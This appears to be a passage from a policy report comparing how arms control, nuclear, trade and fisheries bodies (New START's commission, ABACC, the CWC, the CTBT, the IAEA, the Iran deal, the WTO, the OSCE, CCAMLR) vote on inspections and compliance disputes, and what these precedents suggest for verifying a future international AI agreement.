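- Agreement 7 (April 2017) revised the list of American radiation detectors. If a detector turned out to measure anything besides neutrons, the inspectors had to take it out of the country.

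The Trident agreement is an example of managed access. The inspectors needed to count warheads, the Americans wanted to hide design details, and a ruler helped satisfy both. Inspectors at a data centre would need similar agreements about which records they can read and what software they can bring. Two states can settle such questions by consent if both want the inspections to work.

A new limit on computing power would not qualify for this simplified procedure, because it would change what a state may do. Some smaller changes would be harder to classify. If the two sides updated the formula that converts different kinds of chips into a common unit, one government might see a technical correction and the other a lower limit. Both would have to agree that the change was technical, so either could insist on a formal amendment.

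Article IX of New START also provided for an exchange of telemetry "by mutual agreement". Each year the Bilateral Consultative Commission had to decide how many launches the exchange would cover, and if the two sides made no decision, they exchanged no telemetry. The commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012) set the number for tests carried out in 2011.

Disputes about compliance often stayed open. Russia complained that the United States had converted some Trident II launchers and B-52H bombers in a way that Russia couldn't verify, and argued that the launchers could return to nuclear use. The United States replied that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible. The commission was still discussing the complaint in 2019, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States continued to exclude the converted launchers from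 its count during the dispute, so the lack of a decision favored it over Russia.

### How inspections and meetings stopped

The commission's procedures survived the first years of the conflict over Ukraine. Its two commissioners signed the Trident agreement on 28 February 2014, the day after Russian soldiers seized the parliament in Crimea, and they signed three more agreements over the next four years. Inspections also continued at the full rate. They stopped in stages from 2020:

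- In March 2020 the two countries paused inspections because of the pandemic.
- In October 2021 the commission held its last session, according to Wasil and colleagues.
- In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, complaining that its own inspectors did not have equal access to the United States. In November it called off a commission meeting in Egypt, as the Arms Control Association reported.
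- On 31 January 2023 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty by refusing inspections. It was the first such accusation since New START took effect, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023).
- In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. On 28 February Russia stopped sending data and notifications.
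- In March 2023 the United States proposed an emergency session of the commission, which Russia promptly rejected. The United States then withheld its own data, and from June its notifications.

A different voting rule would not have kept the inspectors in Russia, because Russia refused them even though they already had a right to be there. North Korea did the same in 1993.

Still, Russia had a duty to admit inspectors, so the State Department could find that Russia broke the treaty by keeping them out. The finding on telemetry was weaker. The State Department found that Russia had also broken its duty to discuss how many launches to cover, but without an agreed number, Russia did not owe the United States data on any particular launch.

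The American judgement about Russia's warheads became less precise. For 2024, the State Department concluded with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. It also thought that Russia had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and might have exceeded it slightly at times. Satellites and intelligence could rule out a large violation, while checking for a small one required data exchanges and inspections. (Even those would have left some doubt, as the report concedes.)

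Stopping inspections might do more damage to an AI agreement. Satellites can't show what a data centre's chips are computing, so a state shut out of a rival's data centres might be unable to rule out even a large violation.

The political relationship explains the halt better than the commission's rule does, but general hostility seems to matter less than whether each state still gains from the particular inspections. Relations were already bad in 2014, yet the commission kept working. By 2022 Russia was fighting a much larger war against a country that the United States was arming. It apparently decided that withholding inspections would put pressure on Washington, or at least that it no longer wanted Americans at its nuclear bases.

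All these commissions required both states to agree, so that rule can't explain why they succeeded in some cases and failed in others. Their record also doesn't show what a commission with a neutral casting vote would have done. Such a vote would probably have helped most with factual disputes such as Krasnoyarsk, and least when a state had decided to stop cooperating.

### What has replaced New START

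New START could last ten years, with one extension of up to five years. Both governments had to agree to an extension, so either could veto it. The first Trump administration sought a short extension in 2020 but failed to get one. The Biden administration then proposed the full five years and Russia accepted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which also ended its commission.

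Nothing had replaced New START or its commission by the time the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Shortly after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Such a deal involves no inspections and no commission. According to a Vietnamese report, Tuổi Trẻ's *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*, Russia had offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year but says Washington never replied.

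In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). He expected the talks to take a long time because experts would have to work through the details.

One obstacle to a new treaty between the United States and Russia is that the United States wants China included. China has rejected three-way negotiations since 2019, pointing out that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026). As long as Washington insists on a three-way treaty, China's refusal can hold up a new agreement between the other two, even though China was never a party to the old one.

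At Shenzhen, the three leaders committed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration set no dates or mechanisms for it, according to Rotativo's *Una guerra nuclear no puede ganarse, firman China, EU y Rusia* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reported that analysts thought major agreements unlikely. The dialogue could eventually lead to new inspections, but for now the two largest nuclear powers have no treaty right to inspect each other's long-range weapons and no commission where they can raise complaints.

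### The Brazilian-Argentine agency

In the 1980s, Argentina and Brazil both had uranium enrichment programmes that international inspectors could not visit, and neither country belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In July 1991 they signed an agreement to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a joint body to check compliance, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

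Brazil and Argentina each appoint two of the four members of the commission that supervises ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency. Even a majority of three needs at least one member from each country, so a government cannot be outvoted if its two members vote together. Other two-state bodies, such as the Permanent Indus Commission and the US–Canada International Joint Commission, also have equal membership.

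Unlike the American-Soviet commissions, ABACC has a permanent staff. Its secretariat plans the inspections and selects the inspectors from a list that the commission has approved. Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine plants and vice versa. During an inspection they answer to the agency instead of their own governments. The commission sets the general rules and hears about anything suspicious, but it doesn't have to approve each visit.

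The agreement still leaves serious disputes to the two governments. If one commits a serious breach, the other can suspend or end the agreement and must then notify the United Nations and the Organization of American States. ABACC can report that nuclear material is missing, but it cannot punish anyone.

ABACC has operated for more than three decades without a public crisis between its members. The rule probably explains only part of this, because relations had already improved. The two governments issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy in 1985, and their presidents visited each other's sensitive nuclear sites in 1987 and 1988, years before the agency existed. Neither country appears to have seriously suspected the other of building a bomb after 1991, so no one knows how the commission would handle such an accusation.

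A 1994 agreement between Argentina, Brazil, their joint inspection agency ABACC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also gave the IAEA a right to inspect in both countries. The two agencies share much of the work, but the IAEA reaches its own conclusions and reports to a board on which neither country has a veto. So if Brazil's members blocked a finding in ABACC, Argentina would not have to rely only on its own accusation.

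The international inspectors still had to bargain over access. In 2004, Brazil insisted on keeping the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels to protect what it called commercial secrets. After months of negotiation, the inspectors agreed to view the surrounding pipes and valves without seeing the centrifuges.

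## Who can authorise or stop an inspection in larger bodies?

In a council with dozens of members, the others can outvote the accused state, but the number of votes they need depends on the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's red-light rule, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a green-light rule, under which an inspection needs a majority in favour.

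### The chemical weapons rule

*Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows any party to request a challenge inspection of any site on another party's territory. The requesting state sends its request to the Executive Council and to the Director-General, who heads the inspectorate. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and must tell the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. The Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state takes part in that decision.

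Stopping an inspection takes three quarters of the Council's 41 members, or 31 votes. The accused government would need to get those votes within half a day, while many ambassadors were still waiting for instructions from home. Any 11 members can keep the inspection from being stopped by abstaining or not turning up. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the Council, only 39 members can vote but the threshold stays at 31, so nine members are enough.

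The Council may stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention, so it cannot stop one because the evidence is thin. After the inspection, the Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request one and, if so, whether it should pay some of the costs.

Managed access at the site gives the inspected state most of its protection. The state can keep inspectors outside for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country while the two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see. Meanwhile, it must record the vehicles leaving the site. Recording vehicles makes sense for drums of chemicals, but a data centre operator could delete its logs or send a model abroad by cable. An AI agreement that copied this delay would need a way to preserve records from the moment the operator learns of the inspection request.

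### The test-ban rule

The test-ban treaty has an Executive Council of 51 members. At least 30 must approve an inspection within 96 hours of the request, or preparations stop (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996). During those four days, the Director-General asks the accused state for an explanation, which it must give within 72 hours. According to a US government commentary on the treaty (FAS, *Article IV*), a state with a good explanation has a reason to answer quickly, because the Council can approve the inspection without waiting for the answer.

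| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop an inspection | 30 to approve one |
| Time for the vote | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Default outcome | inspection goes ahead | no inspection |
| Smallest group that can prevent an inspection | 31 | 22 |
| Same, if accuser and accused hold seats but cannot vote | 31 | 20 |
| Smallest group that can guarantee an inspection | 11 | 30 |
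| Same, if accuser and accused hold seats but cannot vote | 9 | 30 |

Abstaining helps the accuser under the chemical weapons rule and the accused under the test-ban rule. Many governments would rather not take sides between two powerful states, so how a rule treats abstentions may matter more than the exact voting threshold.

The test-ban treaty is less clear about whether an accused Council member loses its vote. It says both parties to the dispute "may participate" in the Council's deliberations "without voting", which seems to bar them from voting. But the US commentary explains the clause only as a way to let states outside the Council argue their case. An AI treaty should state plainly whether an accused member can vote, since a government under suspicion will interpret any ambiguity in its own favour.

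The two rules give very different results under the illustrative probabilities used earlier for a council of fifteen (0.7 for a vote in favour of a justified inspection, 0.3 for an unjustified one). If accuser and accused both hold seats but cannot vote, the test-ban rule approves 93% of justified inspections and almost no unjustified ones. The chemical weapons rule allows practically all justified inspections and 87% of unjustified ones. If the accused also has fifteen loyal allies on each council, the test-ban rule approves only about 1% of justified inspections, while the chemical weapons rule still allows more than 99.9%.

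The test-ban Council's seats are divided among six regions, with seven to ten seats each. The three largest regions have 29 votes in total, one short of the number needed to approve an inspection, so approval requires votes from at least four regions. The three smallest have 22, exactly enough to block one. Regions rarely vote as a unit, though, and the smallest ones include governments as far apart politically as Poland and Russia.

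The treaty's drafters also changed the rule as an inspection goes on:

- After up to 25 days, the inspectors send in a progress report. They carry on unless 26 members vote to stop them within 72 hours.
- Drilling for radioactive samples needs 26 votes in favour.
- So does extending the inspection beyond 60 days, by up to 70 more.
- If the inspectors recommend ending early, the inspection ends unless 34 members vote to keep it going.

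Starting an inspection takes 30 votes, but once the inspectors are inside, the accused state needs 26 votes to stop it. Drilling, the most intrusive step, again requires a vote to approve it. A similar system could work for a data centre. Inspectors might begin by counting chips and reading power meters, continue unless a vote stopped them, and need a new vote to approve looking at the code of a training run.

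### How the negotiators settled on 30 votes

The United States wanted a red-light rule for the test ban, under which an inspection would go ahead unless the Council voted to stop it, because some evidence of an explosion fades within days or weeks. According to the Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions*, the United States argued that requiring a vote to approve would lead to politicking and delay. China, India, Pakistan, Russia, Israel and a number of non-aligned countries were more worried about harassment and spying. They wanted every inspection to require approval from two thirds or three quarters of the Council.

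Iran and Australia each tabled a complete draft treaty in early 1996, and surprised many delegations by proposing similar compromises. Both drafts had a quick first phase that was easy to start and a more intrusive second phase that two thirds of the Council would have to approve. Under Iran's draft, an inspection request could rest only on data from the treaty's own monitoring stations, and stopping the first phase would require the votes of three quarters of the Council. Under Australia's draft, the first phase would go ahead unless two thirds objected if the request was based on data from the treaty's stations, but would need two thirds in favour if the request was based only on a state's own intelligence.

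Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, proposed in his text of 28 May that starting an inspection should require a simple majority in favour. The American delegation said it could "live with it", but China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, objected. He argued that starting an inspection was a matter of substance, and that such matters needed two thirds elsewhere in the treaty. Britain, France, Russia and China were willing to accept three fifths, but the United States refused to go above a simple majority. Sha then made it clear that China would not sign without a higher threshold. In August China and the United States settled on 30 of 51 votes, slightly under three fifths. According to the Acronym Institute, this was the only substantive change to the text that Ramaker had declared final in June.

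*China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report from Stanford's CISAC, lists the abuse of inspections in its summary as one of two issues on which China held firm until the end of the talks. This is useful evidence for an AI agreement because China and the United States would probably lead those negotiations too. It suggests that China will resist automatic inspections but can accept a rule that gives it no veto. However, the evidence is thirty years old, and China gave up much less in 1996 than an AI agreement might require. It had already announced that it would suspend nuclear testing, whereas nobody expects it to stop developing AI.

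Under a green-light rule, an accuser has to persuade dozens of governments in four days, which is much easier if they can all look at the same data. The test ban has a worldwide network of seismic and other stations to provide that shared data. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) reports an estimate by American scientists that a state wanting to be 90% sure of evading the seismic stations would have to keep an underground explosion below the equivalent of 100 tons of conventional explosive. Other agreements depend on data from national technical means, which a government may not want to share and others may not trust.

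AI has no shared monitoring network like the test ban's, so an accuser might have only secret intelligence that it could show to a few allies at most. If an inspection needed 30 votes, as it does under the test ban, the accuser could easily fail to get them even when the inspection was justified. A lower threshold for requests based on shared evidence, such as chip sales records or power use, would at least give members a reason to build a common monitoring system.

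### A treaty that 44 states can block

The test ban treaty's voting rules have never applied because the treaty isn't in force. Countries negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus, and India blocked the finished text. The treaty's supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus and adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) calls this ending unusual and confirms that the treaty had still not taken effect.

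The supporters had got round one veto, but the treaty gives 44 named states a veto over its entry into force, because all of them must ratify it first. These states all had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the talks. China's other firm demand in the talks had covered fewer states. According to CISAC, it wanted every state capable of nuclear testing to join before the treaty took full effect, which presumably meant the five declared nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan. After Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing, including those of the United States and China.

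The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, but an interim organisation runs its monitoring stations. The Executive Council that would approve inspections doesn't exist yet, so none can take place. In 2019 the head of US military intelligence said that Russia was probably carrying out very small nuclear tests in secret, which Russia denied. If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have requested an inspection.

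A state worried about cheating has good reason to demand that every important rival join before it is bound. For AI, those rivals would certainly include the United States and China, but every other state named as a requirement could also hold up the agreement. A threshold such as "both leading powers and any ten others" would be far less likely to cause delay than a list of 44 required states.

### Why no challenge inspection has taken place

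No challenge inspection has taken place under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it entered into force in 1997. The voting rule is very unlikely to be the reason, because a state that requests an inspection needs the support of only a few other states for it to go ahead. Several other explanations are common.

The most optimistic explanation, that challenge inspections deter cheating so well that nobody needs one, can be only partly right. They may well deter some states, but the United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran, among others, of breaking the Convention without requesting a challenge inspection of either. If it believes its accusations, it should want the evidence, so something else must be keeping it from asking.

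One likely obstacle is the risk that inspectors will find nothing. The accused state has several days to clean up or move its equipment, and a laboratory that makes small amounts of nerve agent can look much like any other. If the inspectors find no evidence, the accused state will present their report as proof of innocence, and the accuser will look careless or malicious. The accuser must also support its request with information, which may reveal how it learned of the suspected violation.

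An accused state can also retaliate by demanding an inspection in return, perhaps of a military laboratory or a company with valuable secrets. Chalmers and Wingo conclude from cases under the chemical and biological weapons treaties that even a formal request for an explanation gives states a public platform they can misuse. After the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, 45 governments used the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2021 to put formal questions to Russia, which replied with questions of its own. Chalmers and Wingo think confidence is easier to build in private.

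Governments have also had other ways to get answers. Inspectors have visited declared chemical plants thousands of times without anyone making an accusation. Britain invited them to Salisbury in 2018 to identify the nerve agent used there against a former Russian spy. Separate missions investigated chemical attacks in Syria, and in 2018 the parties voted to let the organisation's staff name the attackers.

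Governments rarely say why they have not asked for a challenge inspection, but the main reasons seem to be fear that it would find nothing and fear of retaliation. Both fears would apply to AI. Disuse probably also makes governments less willing to ask, because a first challenge inspection after nearly thirty years would look extraordinarily hostile in a way that a routine one in 1998 would not have.

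Under New START, by contrast, the United States and Russia inspected each other routinely, because a quota inspection does not imply an accusation. A verification body for AI that relied on challenge inspections alone might never carry out an inspection, even with an excellent voting rule. It would be safer to give members a yearly quota of inspections and expect them to use it, and to keep challenge inspections for sites that no quota covers.

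### The IAEA Board and North Korea

The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors has 35 members. According to Forethought, it decides most questions by simple majority and needs two thirds for the budget and a few other matters. Under the Agency's statute, the majority is of members present and voting, so abstentions are not counted. The Board's June 2025 resolution on Iran, for example, passed with 19 votes and would have failed if it had needed two thirds of all members. An accused state with a seat on the Board keeps its one vote.

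The Agency's staff can ask for a special inspection, which covers places or information that routine inspections do not, without a vote. The Director General asks the state for access. The Board's governors have to take a position only if the state refuses. The Board can then decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it at once.

In North Korea's case, this took less than two months. Hans Blix, the Director General, requested access to the two suspected waste sites on 9 February 1993, after chemical analysis suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea replied that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. Later that month the Board met in closed session, saw American satellite photographs of attempts to disguise one of the sites, and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 1 April the Board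 found North Korea in breach by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against and four abstentions.

If the Board had decided by consensus, China alone could have prevented the finding. The case then went to the Security Council, where China did have a veto. On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to let the inspectors do their work. China abstained, but the resolution contained no sanctions, and the special inspection never took place.

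The photographs probably mattered as much as the voting rule, because they gave the governors something to judge besides the staff's word. To share them, the United States had to accept that others would learn what its satellites could see. A government with evidence of a hidden data centre would also have to decide whether to share it and reveal what it can detect.

The Agency has hardly used special inspections since. Its members instead negotiated an additional protocol in 1997, which more than 140 states have brought into force. It usually lets inspectors visit a location at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. The staff decide when to go, so politicians have no say over individual inspections in states that have agreed to the protocol.

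### Five votes out of eight in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. Iran had already accepted inspections of its declared nuclear plants. The hardest question was what would happen if Iran refused to let inspectors into a military base or another site it had not declared.

The negotiators set a 24-day timetable. Once the Agency formally asked for access, it and Iran had 14 days to agree on how to settle its concerns. If they failed, the case went to a Joint Commission of eight members: Iran, China, Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. The commission had seven days to decide, by consensus or by at least five votes, what Iran needed to do, and Iran then had three days to do it.

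Four members could block a decision, but Iran could expect only China and Russia to join it. The United States and the Europeans had the five votes needed to pass a decision without them. Iran could therefore vote on the commission and still lose, which may have been easier for it to accept than being excluded from the decision.

The United States left the deal in May 2018, and the remaining four Western members could no longer reach five votes without Iran, Russia or China. Those three countries could now together block decisions on access, even though the voting rule had not changed. The commission does not appear to have ever voted on a request for access. Drafters who set a threshold by counting likely votes should check what happens if their own side loses a member.

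Critics of the deal also thought 24 days was too long. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the Agency's inspections, warned that Iran might clean up small-scale work in that time. The US government replied that even tiny traces of uranium are very hard to remove. That argument was fairly strong for nuclear material but weaker for work that involved none, such as computer modelling of a warhead. It would be weaker still for AI, because an operator can overwrite a disk in hours. The 24 days began only with the formal request for access, and the exchange of questions before it had no deadline.

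### Snapback

The deal's negotiators also had to plan for the possibility that, if Iran broke the agreement, Russia or China would veto a new Security Council resolution to restore UN sanctions. Under their solution, which the Council adopted in Resolution 2231, any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted.

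Permanent members still had a veto, but they could now use it to ensure that the sanctions returned. To keep the sanctions lifted, Iran's supporters needed nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Britain or France. In effect, a permanent member that accused Iran of breaking the deal could restore the sanctions alone. No court or panel had to confirm the accusation.

The United States made the first attempt to use the procedure in August 2020, and it failed. The United States had left the deal two years earlier but argued that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected this. The Council's president took no further action, and almost everyone apart from the United States behaved as if the sanctions had not returned.

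Britain, France and Germany had a much better claim when they sent their own notification on 28 August 2025, since none of them had left the deal. They cited Iran's stock of enriched uranium, which was far above the deal's limit. Iran, Russia and China argued that the Europeans had failed to keep their own promises and had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes. The Europeans also faced a deadline, because the power to restore the sanctions would have lapsed on 18 October.

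On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members voted for, nine voted against and two abstained, so the resolution failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the deadline by six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, New York time. Iran, Russia and China declared that their return had no legal force and that they did not consider themselves bound by the sanctions.

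Snapback prevented Russia and China from shielding Iran with a veto, as its designers intended, but it could not make them enforce the sanctions, and both matter a great deal to Iran's trade. Each episode also depended on whether the state triggering snapback was entitled to do so, which no vote could settle. If the parties to an AI agreement wanted restrictions on chip exports, for example, to return automatically after a violation, they would have to name someone to decide whether a member was entitled to trigger them. They would also have to accept that one hostile member could trigger the restrictions over a minor breach, or no breach at all.

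### Reverse consensus at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization went further than snapback. Under the trade agreement it replaced in 1995, expert panels heard disputes between governments, but a panel's report became binding only by consensus, so a government that lost could block the report on its own conduct.

The World Trade Organization has used reverse consensus since 1995. Its members adopt a report on a dispute unless everyone present agrees to reject it, including the government that won the case, which has no reason to do so. The same rule applies to setting up a panel and to authorising trade retaliation against a government that ignores a ruling. Reverse consensus amounts to a red-light rule with the highest possible threshold. The Chemical Weapons Convention's Council can stop an inspection over the accuser's objection with 31 votes, whereas under reverse consensus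 the accuser must also agree.

This worked well for over twenty years, until the United States found another way to obstruct it. The losing side could appeal to an Appellate Body of seven judges, three of whom heard each case. Members appointed these judges by ordinary consensus, not reverse consensus, so any government could block an appointment. The United States complained that the judges were exceeding their powers and missing their deadlines, and from 2017 it blocked every new appointment. As terms expired, the number of judges fell, and by 11 December 2019 only one remained, too few to hear new appeals.

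Members of the World Trade Organization cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can therefore block the report by appealing to a body that has no judges. This gives the accused its veto back, although the rule on adopting reports has not changed. About 130 members have backed a proposal to fill the vacancies, but the United States has blocked it month after month. Some trade lawyers argued that the members could have appointed judges by majority vote, which the organisation's founding agreement allows when consensus fails. The members never tried, perhaps because each values its own veto over other decisions. Some have instead agreed among themselves to send appeals to arbitrators.

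A verification body also has to appoint its director, pass its budget and approve its list of inspectors. If any of these decisions needs consensus, a state that cannot stop an inspection can still leave the body with nobody to carry one out. Drafters could let officials stay in office until their successors arrive, and let last year's budget carry over when members fail to agree on a new one. They could also require no more votes for these appointments than for an inspection.

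### Consensus minus one

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), now the OSCE, brought together the states of Europe, the Soviet Union, the United States and Canada, and decided by consensus. As Yugoslavia broke up in violence, CSCE members wanted to be able to act without the consent of the government responsible. At Prague in January 1992, they agreed that they could do so in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of their commitments. All the other members still had to agree, so the rule became known as consensus minus one.

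They used it that July to suspend Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro, and have not used it since. The rule's most obvious weakness is that the target needs only one other member to block its suspension. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the other members could not have suspended Russia this way without the agreement of Belarus, which had let Russian troops attack from its territory. The rule would be just as ineffective in an AI agreement with several members if the target state had one reliable ally among them.

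The Prague rule also covered only political steps outside the accused state's territory, so it could never have authorised an inspection. The same organisation has a different procedure for that, the Moscow Mechanism. Under it, one state with the support of nine others can send experts to investigate a particularly serious human rights problem in another state, and the remaining members don't vote. Ten states out of 57 is a very low threshold for an organisation that otherwise requires consensus.

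In September 2020, seventeen states used the Moscow Mechanism to investigate the crackdown that followed the presidential election in Belarus. Belarus did not cooperate, so the expert they appointed had to work from outside the country, using documents and interviews with witnesses. Within two months he published a report in which he concluded that torture was widespread. Human rights investigators can learn a lot this way because victims and witnesses can talk from abroad. An AI inspector shut out of a data centre would have far less evidence, unless employees came forward or the chips kept records that could be read from outside.

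## What do fisheries, river and seabed commissions show about consensus?

Arms control commissions meet in private and seldom bring a disputed case to a formal decision. Commissions that manage fish, rivers and seabed minerals take contested decisions more often and publish many of them, so their records show more about how governments use a right to refuse. Some also have procedures for getting past a deadlock that have rarely been used in arms control treaties.

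| Body | Who decides | What a decision needs | If members disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic marine commission (CCAMLR) | 26 states and the EU | Consensus | Permanent measures stay and temporary ones lapse |
| South Pacific fisheries organisation | Member governments | Three quarters of votes cast, if consensus fails | An outvoted member can object, and a panel reviews the objection |
| Permanent Indus Commission | One Indian and one Pakistani commissioner | Both commissioners | A neutral expert or a court decides |
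| US–Canada International Joint Commission | Three commissioners from each country | Four of the six | After a 3–3 split, each side reports to its own government |
| International Seabed Authority Council, on mining plans | 36 states | Two thirds, with a majority in each of four chambers, to reject a plan | The plan goes ahead |

### The Antarctic commission and the *Palmer*

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) regulates fishing around Antarctica, mostly for krill and toothfish. It decides matters of substance by consensus, which gives each member a veto. Dialogue Earth's *Controversy over Russian vessel in Antarctica reveals CCAMLR shortcomings* points out that deciding whether a matter is one of substance also requires consensus, so the other members can't take away a government's veto by outvoting it on that question.

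CCAMLR members can send inspectors aboard each other's fishing vessels without consensus. A Chilean patrol ship inspected ten foreign vessels in April and May 2025, according to the *Report of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Commission* (2025). But the commission needs consensus to put a vessel flying a member's flag on its list of illegal fishers, and that member takes part in the decision.

On 19 January 2020, a New Zealand patrol aircraft photographed the Russian vessel *Palmer* in part of the Ross Sea where the fishery was closed. The vessel's satellite tracking data put it nearly 800 nautical miles away. New Zealand concluded that the *Palmer* had falsified its position and asked the commission to add it to the list of vessels involved in illegal, unreported or unregulated fishing. According to CCAMLR's *Report of the Thirty-ninth Meeting of the Commission* (2020), Russia replied that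 it had inspected the vessel in Busan and found no breach. It also claimed that the photographs' metadata showed changes made the day after the flight, and that air patrols did not fit the commission's inspection rules. New Zealand answered that the camera recorded time and position automatically, and that it had sent Russia the full-resolution images.

Many members asked Russia for catch records and verifiable tracking data. Russia said it had supplied the tracking data. According to Dialogue Earth, the commission's secretariat received the data, but Russia did not allow its publication. The members did not reach consensus, so the *Palmer* stayed off the list and could keep fishing.

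Russia also argued that evidence from the accuser could not be neutral, which is a fair point in general. CCAMLR had no independent examiner to compare the photographs with the raw tracking data. An examiner might have settled the dispute, but only if Russia had handed over the data.

At the same meeting, the commission listed another vessel, the *Nika*, after Panama, its flag state, proposed the listing. In 2021 the commission agreed to list a South African vessel, the *El Shaddai*, according to ASOC (2022), a coalition of conservation groups. The commission can therefore list a vessel if its own government is willing. Britain recalled that Russia had blocked the listing of another Russian ship in 2006.

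CCAMLR suspends a member's veto only if the member falls too far behind with its contributions. In 2020, Brazil was more than two years behind, and the commission agreed that Brazil could not block a consensus among the others. A member keeps its veto even when one of its ships is accused of illegal fishing.

Most compliance cases go better than the *Palmer*'s. In 2025 the members agreed on a verdict for all but two of the issues before them, and compliance was above 95% for most of the measures they examined. Consensus seems to work for lapses that a government can admit without much harm to itself. The two unresolved issues arose from a dispute about British vessels. South Korea proposed a new category for such cases, "Differing Views Unresolved", but withdrew it after the members could not agree on it.

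### When a limit expires

The dispute over the British vessels began when Russia vetoed a catch limit for toothfish around South Georgia, a British territory that Argentina also claims. Russia has blocked the limit since 2021, but Britain still licenses vessels to fish there. Argentina, China and Russia maintain that nobody may fish without an agreed limit. Britain and Norway reply that a ban must be explicit, and that the relevant measure, from 1986, only tells the commission to set limits "as necessary". Russia has suggested that two British vessels could go on the list of vessels fishing illegally, but Britain could block their listing, as Russia did for the *Palmer*.

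The 1986 measure evidently did not specify the default outcome. An AI agreement with a computing limit that needed regular renewal would risk the same dispute unless it stated which limit applies when renewal fails.

One krill fishing rule limits the catch in the Atlantic part of the Southern Ocean to 620,000 tonnes a year and has no expiry date. A second rule, added in 2009, spread the catch over several areas so that fleets would not empty the feeding grounds of penguins and whales, but it had to be renewed periodically. *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty* (Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy, 2024) describes how the two countries blocked the renewal in 2024. The second rule then lapsed, and fleets could take the whole 620,000 tonnes from one place.

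The following season ended early, in August 2025, because the fleets had reached the overall limit. They exceeded it by 4,917 tonnes, or less than 1%. An industry association told Mongabay that its members were still voluntarily avoiding 74,000 square kilometres of penguin feeding grounds (*Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules*, 2025). The overall limit remains in place despite pressure from China to lift it and a 2026 Norwegian proposal to allow larger catches, which failed to win consensus.

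So the veto ended the rule with an expiry date and protected the other one. Governments that want a computing limit to last should leave out the expiry date, although some may refuse to sign a limit that cannot lapse.

Consensus also slows improvements in monitoring. In 2025 the members rejected or failed to agree on three proposals: that governments pass on vessel tracking data within an hour of receiving it, that ports inspect every vessel landing a catch from the area, and that every krill vessel carry at least one observer appointed under the commission's international scheme. They did agree to keep a record of the carrier ships that collect catches at sea. Several of the failed proposals would have helped with a case like the *Palmer*'s. Passing on tracking data sooner, for example, leaves less time to alter it.

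### Ten years without a new protected area

In 2009 CCAMLR's members committed to a network of marine protected areas. They have created two, one near the South Orkney Islands in 2009 and one in the Ross Sea in 2016. Five more proposals are pending, according to The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas*. China and Russia have been the main opponents. In 2022 they blocked three proposed areas that the EU, the United States and 23 other countries supported, according to The Independent's *Russia, China block plans for Antarctic marine protections*. With 25 of 27 members in favour, those proposals would have passed under any of the usual qualified majorities.

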